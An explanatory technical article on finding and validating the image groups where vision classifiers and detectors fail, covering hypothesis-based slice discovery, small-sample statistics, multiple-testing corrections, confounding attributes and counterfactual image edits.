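Someone who downloads a classifier from the web may have no labelled images for its task. *Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only a written description of the task. According to a poster by Guimard and colleagues, the method uses a text search to retrieve images for each value of a suspected bias, then tests the classifier on them. They report that, on two public datasets, it found biases that the original annotations didn't cover and outperformed a recent method that relies on annotations.

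If the retrieved images have no labels, the search phrase has to serve as the label. Suppose 10% of the pictures retrieved for "blond man" show men with brown hair, while only 2% of those for "blond woman" show women with brown hair. A perfect classifier would then seem 8 points less accurate on men. AdaVision's users can mark such pictures as off-topic, but a fully automatic method has to rely on the search engine. The retrieved images may also differ from those the classifier will be used on in practice.

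### Testing sentences instead of tags

*GH-ESD*, first released in December 2025 as SliceLens, extends this approach to object detection and to segmentation, where a model marks which pixels belong to each object. It treats each object or error in a picture separately. Its hypotheses are short descriptions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", from two sources.

For the first source, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro lists reasons why a model might fail at a task, based on a brief description of the task. Some of these are ready to test, such as "bicycle at night", while others are broad attributes, such as colour or type. For the second source, a vision-language model describes marked regions in a sample of the images, focusing on those broad attributes. A language model then extracts values from the descriptions, merges the ones that mean the same, and turns them into phrases.

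To match hypotheses to objects, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B receives the picture, the coordinates of a box and a hypothesis, and has to answer yes or no. Before it produces a word, the model assigns every possible word a number called a logit. The matching score uses the logits *z* of the two answers:

$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the logit is 3 for "yes" and 1 for "no", the score is 0.88. Unlike a tag, the score shows how strongly the model favours one answer. In a test on part of the benchmark, this score reached a mean average precision of 0.47, compared with 0.23 when the model wrote down a number instead and 0.18 when it could give "not sure" as a third answer.

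Matching individual objects instead of whole pictures also helps. For the hypothesis "faces partially hidden by objects", precision@10 was 0.80 when the software matched individual faces and 0.60 when it matched whole pictures. A picture of a crowd may contain one partially hidden face that the detector misses and 20 visible ones that it finds.

### A test that errors rise with the score

GH-ESD then tests whether errors become more likely as objects fit the hypothesis better. It keeps the objects with a score above 0.5, sorts them by score and moves a window along the list, ignoring windows with fewer than about five objects. In each window *w*, it fits a straight line to the errors as a function of the score. The test statistic is the steepest slope:

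$$\text{Trend}(h)=\max_{w}\;\text{slope}_w$$

A hypothesis *h* passes if this value exceeds 0.2. For example, "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed, but "very distant cars" failed because its errors didn't rise consistently.

This rule is easy to pass by chance. Suppose a window holds five objects with scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and the detector misses only the one with the highest score. The slope is then 1.6, eight times the threshold of 0.2. If the miss fell on one of the five objects at random, the slope would exceed the threshold in two cases out of five. The software also keeps the steepest slope it finds, so a hypothesis with many windows has many chances to pass.

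A rising trend also differs from an error gap. A detector might miss 60% of the bicycles that lie on the ground, at every score above 0.5, and 10% of all other bicycles. The underlying trend above 0.5 is flat, so the test could reject the hypothesis even though the failure is severe. If errors instead rise from 2% at a score of 0.5 to 14% at a score of 1, the slope is 0.24 and the hypothesis passes, even if the detector misses 20% of objects overall and so does better than usual on this group.

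A stricter version requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between score and error, with a *p*-value below 0.05. Its results remained stable after a correction for testing many hypotheses. Measured against failures that experts had described in advance, it reached an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the slope test, so the extra protection against chance does not seem to lower the score. The slope test scored on average 3.7% higher than a fixed threshold on the error rate.

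### 102 sentences against 3,666 tags

The GH-ESD paper compares sentences with tags by running GH-ESD and HiBug2 on an object detection benchmark with 21 known failures. A language model judges which of the discovered names match one of these failures. In the table, precision is the share of names that match a known failure, and recall is the share of known failures that have a matching name.

| Method | Names | Precision | Recall |
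|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD, sentences | 102 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| HiBug2, tags and combinations of up to three | 3,666 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

An engineer who read every name would have to discard about 27 from GH-ESD and more than 2,300 from HiBug2, but would find fewer of the failures with HiBug2. One reason is that tags can't easily express relations. The tags "bicycle" and "occluded" don't record what is in front of the bicycle, and no simple combination of tags describes a dumpster that looks like a truck.

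The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses, so it may favour descriptions phrased like its own. The experts had also described the failures in prose rather than tags, which makes a match with a sentence easier to recognise. These effects could account for part of the difference in precision, but not for one list being 36 times as long as the other.

### How much depends on what the language model knows

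Most of GH-ESD's performance comes from the language model's general knowledge. Hypotheses based on that knowledge alone had a precision@10 of 0.62, and those based on the region descriptions alone had 0.21. Using both raised it to 0.73, so the descriptions added failures that the language model hadn't proposed.

General knowledge may be especially useful on this benchmark. The experts defined its failures by studying the combined errors of several detectors, which favours problems that many detectors share, such as blur and occlusion. Chen and colleagues found that the worst 10% of slices overlapped by 86% on average among four object detectors, but by 31% among three bear classifiers. A language model can predict that a detector will miss partly hidden cars without any information about that detector, but it is less likely to predict that most of the old people in a particular training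 set are men.

Such guesses can still be useful for classifiers. Chen and colleagues had GPT predict error slices for the bear classifier from the list of attributes and values, with no information about the classifier's errors. Accuracy on the predicted slices was 18.4% below the overall figure. The drop was only 7.6% on slices made by taking known bad slices and replacing one value with a similar one.

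GH-ESD can still miss attributes, because its region descriptions focus on attributes from the language model's first list. The images supply new values for those attributes, such as "by car" for occlusion, but if lighting isn't on the list, the descriptions may never mention it.

The choice of language model made almost no difference on the most strongly biased version of NICO++. Precision@10 was 0.69 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 with GPT-4o and 0.67 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But GH-ESD's task description for NICO++ already lists the spurious attributes that the method is supposed to find, which are six contexts including water, rock and dim lighting. The description for Waterbirds also mentions that the birds were cut out of photographs and placed on different backgrounds. These tests therefore show that a language model can turn hints into hypotheses, but an engineer with an unfamiliar dataset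 would not have such hints to give it.

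## Checking a name on new images

To test whether a model makes more errors on a named group such as "blond men", an engineer collects new images that match the name, confirms each match by eye, and compares the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the whole class. Johnson and colleagues tested 136 descriptions this way, and about half of the descriptions failed the test.

### 15 people, 60 slices and 180 descriptions

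The researchers fine-tuned a small model, ResNet-18, to recognise objects in MS-COCO and planted no failures in it. For each of five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four slices from each of three sources: Domino; PlaneSpot, which clusters images using the classifier's internal representation and its confidence; and a baseline that drew misclassified images at random.

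The participants were 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each described 12 of the 60 slices without knowing which algorithm had produced them, and three different people described each slice. For each slice, a participant saw the top 20 images, with red borders around the errors, wrote one description that fitted as many images as possible, and marked the ones it fitted.

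To check a description, the researchers had CLIP rank the images of that class by similarity to the phrase. They then looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They wrote rules for what counted. For "people feeding a giraffe", for example, the picture had to show at least one person, and either the person or the giraffe had to be holding food. The labellers did not know which algorithm lay behind a description or how the model had done on the images. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the 180 descriptions and dropped the rest. (The group sizes in an appendix add up to 138.)

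They compared accuracy on these images with accuracy on the 100 images closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". They chose this baseline over the whole class because CLIP tends to favour clear, typical pictures. The model recognised the broccoli in 88% of those 100 images, but in only 58% of all the broccoli images.

A description counted as correct if the gap was above 20 points. The table shows the share of correct descriptions for this check and for two variations. The results in the last column come from a search for images that fit the description better than they fit the class name.

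| Source of the slice | Main check | Same images, compared with the whole class | Other search, compared with the whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All descriptions | 51% | 37% | 68% |

In the main check, only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The three sources kept the same order throughout, so there is reasonable evidence that Domino helps. But the overall share of correct descriptions ranged from 37% to 68% depending on how the researchers found and compared the images, so 51% shouldn't be taken as a general success rate.

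Confirming the matches by eye did not remove this problem. In a trial with five descriptions, the model's accuracy on confirmed matches was 47% for images from the first search and 30% for images from the second. Both sets of images fitted the descriptions, but the second set was harder for the model.

### Why a fitting description can still be wrong

Participants marked an average of about 13 of the 20 images as fitting their description for Domino and PlaneSpot, and about 9 for the random errors. Descriptions that fitted more of the slice were not noticeably more reliable. The number of matching images had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with the size of the gap and 0.06 with whether the description was correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for the two algorithms.

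Johnson and colleagues suggest this happens because the algorithms look for images with high error rates, and so pick too many of the failures within a group. The same effect appears in the earlier example of misclassified faces with hats, where "wearing a hat" fitted every image in the slice but the error gap was zero.

People also disagreed about what a slice showed. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three differed for 30%. Actual agreement may be lower, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. An engineer who asks one colleague to name a slice therefore gets only one of several plausible names to test.

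### The limits of the study

The study covers one small model and five everyday objects. Its participants knew about machine learning but had no special knowledge of the images, so a radiologist looking at X-rays might form better hypotheses. The significance test seems to treat the descriptions as independent, although three people described each slice and each algorithm supplied only 20 slices.

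The check could show an accuracy gap where none exists, because CLIP ranked every test image of the class, apparently including the 20 that the participant had already seen. Suppose the model's accuracy is 80% on both the group and the class. If 10 of the 40 matching images are errors from the slice and the other 30 are new, the model will get about 24 of the 40 right, or 60%, which is 20 points below its accuracy on the class.

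People also wrote all the descriptions, whereas most methods in this field use software to write them. No one seems to have directly repeated the study with machine-written names. The closest work is Gao and colleagues' comparison of Domino and AdaVision.

The average failure rates limit how many of Domino's names could pass a 20-point threshold. ViT-H/14 failed on 1.3% of ordinary pictures of the objects, so a name passes only if its failure rate is above 21.3%. The usable names from templates had an average failure rate of 8.6%, so at most 8.6/21.3, or 40%, of them could pass, even if all the others had a failure rate of zero. For the usable names from a captioner, the limit is 34%. Counting the nonsensical and off-target names as wrong lowers the limits to about 15% for templates and 23% for the captioner.

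That is much worse than the 73% for people describing Domino's slices, but the classifiers were very different. ViT-H/14 made so few mistakes that Domino's default setting produced slices with no errors, and Gao and colleagues had to increase the weight on the labels. The same calculation for the weaker ResNet-50 gives limits of 57% and 71% for the usable names, so the comparison remains largely inconclusive.

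### How much 20 images can show

Even with perfectly chosen images, a small sample gives a rough answer. If the model's true accuracy on a group is *a*, the standard error of the accuracy measured on *n* images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 20 images and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the measured accuracy will often be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images, or 80.

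The comparison sample also adds some uncertainty. With 40 matching images at 70% accuracy and 100 comparison images at 88%, the standard error of the gap is about 8 points. If the measured gap were 25 points, the true gap could be as small as 10 or as large as 40. *GH-ESD* replaces the threshold with a test for a rising trend in errors, but that test can also be wrong when there are few images.

The usual interval of two standard errors on either side is also unreliable for small samples. If the model gets all 20 images right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certain to be 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also perform poorly, and recommends Bayesian intervals or frequentist methods designed for small samples. In the 20-image example, a Bayesian interval that initially treats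 every accuracy as equally likely runs from about 84% to 100%.

### Testing 200 names at once

A method that lists attributes may test hundreds of them. For each one, an engineer can calculate a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the attribute made no difference. With the common cutoff of 0.05, testing 200 harmless attributes produces on average

$$200\times0.05=10$$

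false finds. Each would come with a readable name and a low measured accuracy.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests (*Robust subgroup discovery*, 2021). With 200 attributes, a cutoff of 0.05 becomes 0.00025, which is hard to meet with few images. If the model's accuracy on the class is 70%, an attribute with 20 images would pass only if the model got five or fewer of them right. With 80 images, an accuracy of about 50% would be low enough.

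The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false finds among all the finds, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes. The engineer sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

where *k* is its position in the list, *m* is the number of tests and α is the acceptable share of false finds. Every attribute up to that position passes. With 200 tests and α = 0.05, the cutoff for the twentieth attribute is 0.005, which is 20 times the Bonferroni cutoff. This suits an engineer who can tolerate a few wrong names on a list, while Bonferroni is safer if a single wrong name would be expensive.

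Both corrections require knowing the total number of tests in advance, which isn't possible for someone who keeps thinking of new attributes. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) uses α-investing for this case. The procedure starts with a budget for false discoveries, uses some of it on each test, and adds to it after each significant result.

Splitting the data reduces the number of tests to correct for. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups on which a classifier performs unusually, searches one part of the data and tests the resulting groups on the other. If a search over 200 attributes leaves 12 names, the engineer corrects for only 12 tests on the held-out images. However, each part contains fewer images of any rare attribute.

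To get its *p*-values, *SubROC* draws 1,000 random sets of held-out examples with the same size and class balance as the group, then counts how often a set's result is at least as extreme as the group's. This avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution and prevents a hard class from making a group look bad. But 1,000 random sets can't reliably establish a *p*-value much below 0.001. Applying the Bonferroni cutoff for 200 attributes would require at least 4,000 sets.

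### When the search returns the wrong images

Checking every match by eye is practical for a few dozen images but not for hundreds of thousands. If nobody checks, images without the attribute dilute the result. Suppose the model's error rate is 40% on images with the attribute and 10% on the rest, and 60% of the retrieved images really have it. The measured error rate is then

$$0.6\times40\%+0.4\times10\%=28\%$$

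The figure for images without the attribute is 10%, so the difference appears to be 18 points when it is really 30. An engineer who required a 20-point difference would reject a correct name.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, show how to correct for this. Let *p* be the share of images labelled as having the attribute that really have it, and *q* the share labelled as lacking it that really lack it. If *e₁* and *e₀* are the measured error rates in those two sets, the true error rate with the attribute is

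$$\frac{q\,e_1-(1-p)\,e_0}{p+q-1}$$

In the example, *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 1, so the formula gives (0.28 − 0.4 × 0.10)/0.6, or 40%. The formula assumes that the model errs equally often whether or not the labelling software recognises the attribute, and Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true. The result also depends on the estimate of *p*, and they checked only 60 images per attribute by hand to estimate it. An estimate of 0.5 instead of 0.6 would give 46%.

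They tried the correction on CelebA with a classifier that often labelled people in hats as objects. CLIP identified 7,393 images as women in hats, but the dataset's labels put the number at only 2,947, so at most 40% of CLIP's matches could be right. The classifier's error rate on CLIP's matches was 38%. The correction raised this estimate to 61%, closer to the true rate of 69% on women in hats. For people in hats without beards, the correction overshot, giving 69% when the true rate was 51%.

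A search can also miss images that have the attribute. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, discuss a text classifier that may wrongly flag harmless comments about Muslims as toxic. A search for "muslim" or "islam" finds only the obvious comments, so they have a language model decide whether each comment is related to Muslims. This finds more cases, but the model can apply the name too broadly. For example, it selected a comment that criticises Turkey's ruling party and doesn't mention religion.

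### Looking for counter-examples

Most tools help users find more images like those that suggested the name, which can reinforce a wrong idea. Johnson and colleagues propose retrieving images that contradict the name instead. For "broccoli on pizza", an engineer would look for pizzas where the model recognises the broccoli and other dishes where it doesn't. If the model misses broccoli just as often in pasta and stir-fries, "broccoli mixed with other food" is probably a better name. The engineer should then test the new name on another set of images, having used the first set to choose it.

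A practical check could go as follows:

1. Before collecting images, write down what counts as a match and how large a gap would justify acting on the name.
2. Use images that played no part in finding or naming the slice, and remove duplicates of the slice's own images.
3. Search in more than one way, and confirm each match without looking at the model's prediction.
4. Choose the comparison images from the same source and with the same kind of search.
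5. Report the number of images and an interval along with the gap. If the interval includes gaps too small to matter, collect more images.
6. Count every name tested, including the ones that failed, and correct for that number.
7. Search for images with the attribute that the model gets right, and for similar images without it that the model gets wrong.
8. If the name passes, treat it as a group with a high error rate, since something that merely accompanies the attribute may be causing the errors.

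## When the named attribute accompanies the errors without causing them

Images with the named attribute can have a higher error rate in every new batch even though changing the attribute would not change the errors. Suppose an insect classifier gets 40% of pictures wrong when the insect is small and 10% when it is large, and nothing else affects its accuracy. Of the pictures with flowers, 80% show a small insect, compared with 20% of the others. The classifier would then get about 340 of every 1,000 pictures with flowers wrong, and about 160 of every 1,000 without, even though the flowers have no effect on its accuracy.

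| | Small insect | Large insect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With flowers | 320 of 800 (40%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 340 of 1,000 (34%) |
| Without flowers | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

The error rate is 18 points higher with flowers, but among insects of the same size, flowers make no difference. A significance test won't reveal that "flowers" is the wrong name, because the standard error of the 18-point difference is only about 2 points, and a larger sample would make the name look even more certain. The error gap here is 9 points, but it would exceed a 20-point threshold if flowers were rarer and size had a larger effect on errors.

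The 18 points are the difference in the share of small insects multiplied by the effect of size:

$$(0.8-0.2)\times(40-10)=18$$

An attribute that merely accompanies a single yes-or-no cause can't show a larger accuracy difference than the cause itself, because the shares of two groups that have the cause can't differ by more than 1. This helps rule out rival explanations. In the earlier example, the classifier got 95% of blond women and 45% of blond men right. If hair length were the whole cause, it would have to change accuracy by at least 50 points, and by about 71 points if 90% of the men and 20% of the women had short hair.

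The ants on flowers may be a real case of this. In Kim and colleagues' results, CLIP did worse than usual on ants whose captions mentioned a flower, but slightly better than usual (33.3%) on ants whose captions contained "close", presumably from "close-up". Ants on flowers may be smaller in the picture, but the paper doesn't compare ants of the same size with and without flowers.

### Where such names come from

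The most obvious way an attribute can accompany errors without causing them is by occurring together with the attribute that does. Several studies had found that X-ray classifiers detect a collapsed lung better in one sex than in the other, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) traced much of this difference to chest drains. In one dataset, 49.5% of the men with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 42.8% of the women. In another dataset, CheXpert, drains were about equally common among men and women with a collapsed lung, but 23.0% of the men without one had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. The classifier rated a collapsed lung as more likely when a drain was present, in both sexes and whether or not the patient had the condition.

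Olesen and colleagues then compared the classifier's performance on men and women in CheXpert twice. With the natural mix of patients, AUROC differed significantly between the sexes (p < 0.001). After they made drains equally common in both sexes, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). This doesn't prove that no difference remained, and they didn't test whether patients' other illnesses contributed. Their description of the worst-performing clusters also reverses the drain pattern that their explanation predicts, which looks like a slip. Still, the result explains why balancing the sexes in training hadn't closed the gap.

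In the same study, ECG cables are a possible cause of errors in detecting atelectasis, another kind of lung collapse. Cables appeared in 95% of the labelled images in the worst cluster of patients without the condition, compared with 10% in the best cluster. But the researchers didn't repeat the balancing test for cables, which may also be more common on sicker patients.

Some attribute names pick out pictures that are hard for any classifier because the object is distant, hidden or blurred. Kim and colleagues mixed ordinary ImageNet pictures with copies covered in artificial frost, so they knew what made the copies harder. The keywords for the errors included "glass" and "window", with accuracies of 47.1% and 55.9%, against 67.7% overall. An engineer who responded by collecting pictures of windows would not be addressing the frost. The towels and pillows that VISLIX identified as the cause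 of a dog detector's errors probably also pick out pictures that are hard for another reason.

A picture can also contain too little information to determine its label. CLIP recognised 53.0% of the monasteries in ImageNet, but only 17.6% of those with the keyword "interior". The indoor setting may well cause these errors, but more training pictures of interiors might not help much, because a vaulted room can look the same in a monastery and a church.

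Wrong and ambiguous labels produce names that describe the labelling. Besides the bees labelled "fly", Kim and colleagues found wild boars labelled "pig" and pictures labelled "computer mouse" that showed a desk with a computer on it. The classifier's prediction, "desktop computer", counted as an error even though the computer was in the picture.

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) measured this problem on a larger scale. They ranked the images in 357 ImageNet classes by how strongly each showed cues that people had judged irrelevant to the label, then tested 89 models on the ten highest- and ten lowest-ranked images per class. Models usually did better when the cue was present, but did worse in 15.7% of the classes. For "car wheel", where the cue was the body of a car, average accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the images that showed it most strongly.

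This may happen because many of the pictures contain objects from several classes. According to a second set of ImageNet labels, which lists every class present in a picture, this was true of 80% of the images with the strongest cues in the five classes with the largest drops of this kind, compared with 8% of those with the weakest. A model that answers with a type of car may therefore be marked wrong even though that car is in the picture. Removing the car body would probably change the answer, so "car" may pass a causal test, but the sensible repair is to accept both labels or crop the picture.

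A name can also be too specific. Kim and colleagues present "bamboo" as more informative than "land" for the waterbirds that a classifier gets wrong. But the Waterbirds dataset has two land backgrounds, bamboo and broadleaf forest, and replacing bamboo with broadleaf forest would probably leave many of the errors in place. Bamboo matters compared with a lake but perhaps hardly at all compared with other trees, so whether it causes the errors depends on the comparison. An engineer can compare accuracy for waterbirds on bamboo, on other forest and on land as a whole, and use the broader name if the three are similar.

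The naming model may also share the association it is supposed to report. Konforti and colleagues trained a model to label the sex of people in CelebA and found a slice of misclassified women. When they ran two other naming methods on this slice, B2T returned "native" and Domino returned "man". Domino's CLIP model seems to have made the same mistake as the classifier, so the name repeats the error without explaining it. This is a single slice chosen to illustrate the problem, and the researchers had adapted B2T to work on slices.

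An attribute that doesn't cause the errors can still appear to cause them in a test on new images if the model that named it also retrieves the images. Suppose CLIP associates flowers with bees, so when it searches pictures of ants for "flower", it ranks ants that look like bees highest. A person can discard the pictures without flowers, but the remaining ants will still look more like bees than most ants on flowers do. If the classifier also confuses ants with bees, it will do badly on these pictures whether or not flowers matter. Searching with a different model, or taking all the flower pictures from a labelled collection, reduces this risk.

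### Comparing like with like in existing data

An engineer who suspects that size explains the effect of flowers can stratify the data, which means comparing images with and without flowers separately for each size. A weighted average then combines the results:

$$\text{adjusted difference}=\sum_s P(s)\,\big[e(\text{flower},s)-e(\text{no flower},s)\big]$$

Here *s* is the size, *P*(*s*) is the share of all images with that size, and *e* is the error rate. In the example, both differences in brackets are zero, so the adjusted difference is also zero.

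Matching gives the same answer. The engineer pairs flower pictures with flowerless ones that show an insect of the same size. There are only 200 small insects without flowers and 200 large insects with flowers, which limits the engineer to 400 pairs. The classifier gets 100 of the 400 pictures in each group wrong, or 25%. But 600 flower pictures are left unmatched, and the standard error of the difference rises from about 2 percentage points to 3.

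With many attributes, regression uses the data more efficiently. A logistic regression predicts the odds of an error from all the attributes at once:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{error})}{1-P(\text{error})}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{flower}+\beta_2\,\text{small}+\dots$$

If the engineer leaves out size, flowers appear to multiply the odds of an error by 2.7. With size in the model, the factor for flowers is 1 and the factor for a small insect is 6. Regression doesn't need images for every combination of attributes, but this model assumes that each attribute multiplies the odds by the same factor regardless of the others. If flowers matter only for small insects, the engineer has to add a term for that combination.

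None of these methods can adjust for an attribute that nobody has recorded, and recording it badly is nearly as harmful. Suppose the software that labels insects as small or large is right 80% of the time, whether or not the picture contains flowers. Many of the flower pictures it labels "large" show small insects, but few of the other pictures labelled "large" do. Among pictures labelled "large", the error rates are 25% with flowers and about 12% without. Among those labelled "small", they are about 38% and 25%. Stratifying by these labels therefore leaves about 13 points of the 18-point gap, even though the labels look reasonably accurate. This matters because most naming methods get their attributes from captioners or taggers.

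Some combinations of attributes may also be missing from the data. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, discuss a well-known test of commercial software that labels a person's gender. The test used portraits of members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa, and the software made significantly more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups. But the portraits also had a correlation between hair length and skin colour, and almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair. Stratifying therefore can't show how the software would do on light-skinned women with short hair.

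Each added attribute multiplies the number of possible combinations, which makes missing combinations more likely and is also why Chen and colleagues needed a faster search. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so 2,000 images average about two per combination, and many combinations have none when attributes are correlated. Regression still produces an estimate for an empty combination, but only by extrapolating from the others.

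Adjusting for the wrong attribute can hide a real cause. If petals cover part of the insect, flowers cause errors by reducing how much of it is visible. An engineer who compares only insects with the same visible area will find that flowers make no difference, although removing the petals would help. The engineer should therefore adjust for attributes the flower doesn't affect, such as the camera's distance, and not for visible area.

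### Does the namer need access to the classifier?

Konforti and colleagues object to using outside captioners and language models because these aren't connected to the classifier's decisions. Their method, CB-SLICE, works on classifiers that predict concepts before the label. Their main example is a group of landbirds misclassified as waterbirds. B2T and Domino identified backgrounds such as "beach" and "ocean" for a slice of this kind, while CB-SLICE found that the classifier had wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the images with that size label show waterbirds, so this mistake pushes the classifier towards "waterbird". Konforti and colleagues also note that the classifier got about 80% of landbirds on water right, so the background alone doesn't determine the error.

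This detail is useful, and an outside model couldn't have supplied it, but it doesn't rule out the background as a cause. The version of the classifier that correctly classified 80.6% of landbirds on water did so for 99.7% of landbirds on land. Unless the landbirds on water were also larger, water must be part of the cause, even though most of these birds are still classified correctly. The water may have led the classifier to predict the wrong size. In that case, "medium size" describes a step inside the classifier and "water" describes what triggered it, and "water" is the more useful name for someone collecting new pictures.

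To use CB-SLICE, an engineer with an ordinary network would have to train a concept-based one, and the two may fail differently. In tests by Konforti and colleagues, an ordinary network got 75.0% of waterbirds on land right, while the two concept-based versions got 47.7% and 63.6%. Even an accurate explanation of the concept-based network's errors may therefore explain the original network's errors poorly. CB-SLICE is also limited to the concepts in its labels.

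The case for outside models is that the attribute they name can help engineers collect useful data even if it doesn't cause the errors. In the insect example, flowers have no effect on the errors, but 80% of new pictures with flowers would show the small insects the engineer needs, compared with 50% of pictures collected without regard to flowers. This advantage depends on flowers and small insects still appearing together in the new pictures. If the engineer hires a photographer who takes close-ups of insects on flowers, the pictures may contain no small insects.

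The people who build and use these tools mostly claim no more than this. Kim and colleagues intend their keywords to assist people, who make the final judgement. Yang and colleagues treat the output of slice discovery as hypotheses that need separate validation on all the examples that fit the name. The chest drain study also named clusters first and tested afterwards. It formed the clusters from the classifier's own representation, but people supplied the names, and the strongest evidence came from the balancing test.

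Classifiers trained on the same data tend to fail in similar ways, which is another argument for outside models. When Wang and colleagues compared how much each ImageNet class depended on irrelevant cues, the correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.69. A second model can therefore give reasonable hints about the first, but that correlation accounts for only about half of the variation between classes. CLIP, which most naming methods use, learned from different data and was among the models that depended least on these cues.

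Counting how many names turn out to be causal would do more to settle the dispute, but few studies seem to have tried. The 51% figure from Johnson and colleagues concerns error rates, and Konforti and colleagues judge the quality of names by example. Balakrishnan and colleagues come closest to a count. They compared the usual test on real portraits with one on generated faces that varied one or more attributes at a time. The test on portraits identified gender and skin colour as sources of error, while the test on generated faces identified gender, hair length, age and facial hair. Of the two names from the portraits, only gender held up, but two names are far too few to estimate a rate, and the researchers had chosen the attributes in advance instead of using a naming model.

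## Generating images to test whether the attribute causes the errors

An engineer can test whether flowers cause an insect classifier's errors by adding a flower to a picture of an ant, changing nothing else, and checking whether the prediction changes. If the ant is the same size in both pictures, its size can't explain a different prediction. Unlike stratifying and regression, this test doesn't require the engineer to have recorded the size.

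Researchers call the edited picture a counterfactual image. Text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions, can make such images for almost any attribute that has a name.

### Counting the predictions that change

Let *e* be 1 if the model gets an image wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The effect of an attribute *a* is the average change in *e* over *n* pairs:

$$\text{effect}(a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[e(x_i^{a})-e(x_i)\big]=\frac{b-c}{n}$$

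Here *x_i* is the original image and *x_i^a* is the version with the attribute. *b* is the number of pairs where the prediction changes from right to wrong when the attribute is added, and *c* is the number where it changes from wrong to right.

Suppose an engineer adds flowers to 200 pictures, of which the model originally got 40 wrong. After the edit, 30 pictures turn from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The model now gets 60 wrong, so the effect is 10 points. If flowers made no difference, each of the 40 changed predictions would have been equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

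$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(30-10)^2}{30+10}=10$$

This corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.002. The standard error of the effect is

$$\frac1n\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

or about 3.1 points. With two unrelated sets of 200 pictures and the same error rates, it would be 4.3 points, so the engineer would need about twice as many pictures for the same precision. However, ten edits of one photograph are not ten independent pairs, because a photograph that is hard to classify affects all of them.

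Editing can also cause errors by itself, for example by blurring the insect. The engineer therefore makes a second set of edits that shouldn't matter, such as changing the colour of a leaf in the corner. If these edits change 12 predictions from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, and accuracy falls by 2 points as a result, about 8 points of the original effect can be attributed to the flowers.

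That remainder is less certain than the *p*-value of 0.002 suggests. If the two sets of edits used different photographs, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points, so the effect of the flowers could range from almost nothing to about 16 points. A better design applies both edits to the same photographs and compares the two edited versions directly with McNemar's test.

### Generating, captioning and generating again

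*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) uses generated images both to propose a name and to test it. The text-to-image model Imagen generates many pictures from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The software groups the misclassified pictures by wrong label and appearance, and a captioner describes each group in short sentences. The software then adds these sentences to the prompt, generates new pictures and checks whether the error rate rises. Finally, it tests each sentence separately and removes adjectives, shortening, for example, "it is on a yellow flower" to "it is on a flower".

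The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 classifier. Only serious mistakes count as errors. These are judged by the classifier's top three guesses and exclude confusion between closely related classes.

| Prompt | All errors | Specific mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | 0.48% | 0.0014% taken for a bee |
| A fly on a flower | 4.11% | 0.72% taken for a bee |
| A crayfish | 0.93% | 0.00047% taken for a chain-link fence |
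| A crayfish in a net | 6.31% | 1.73% taken for a chain-link fence |

Wiles and colleagues emphasise the ratios. Mentioning a flower in the prompt made the classifier 497 times as likely to mistake a fly for a bee, but raised the overall error rate by only 3.6 percentage points. Imagen also generates each picture from scratch, so the pictures with and without flowers are not matched pairs, and the flies on flowers may be smaller or face a different way.

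The researchers repeated the test with images from other sources. Among 30 images per prompt from another generator, DALL·E 2, the number of flies mistaken for bees rose from none to nine when the prompt mentioned a flower. Among 30 real pictures per Google search, it rose from none to two when the search mentioned a flower, and the number of crayfish mistaken for fences rose from none to four when the search mentioned a net. If the flower and the net had no effect, differences this large would occur about 49% and 11% of the time, respectively, so the real pictures add little evidence.

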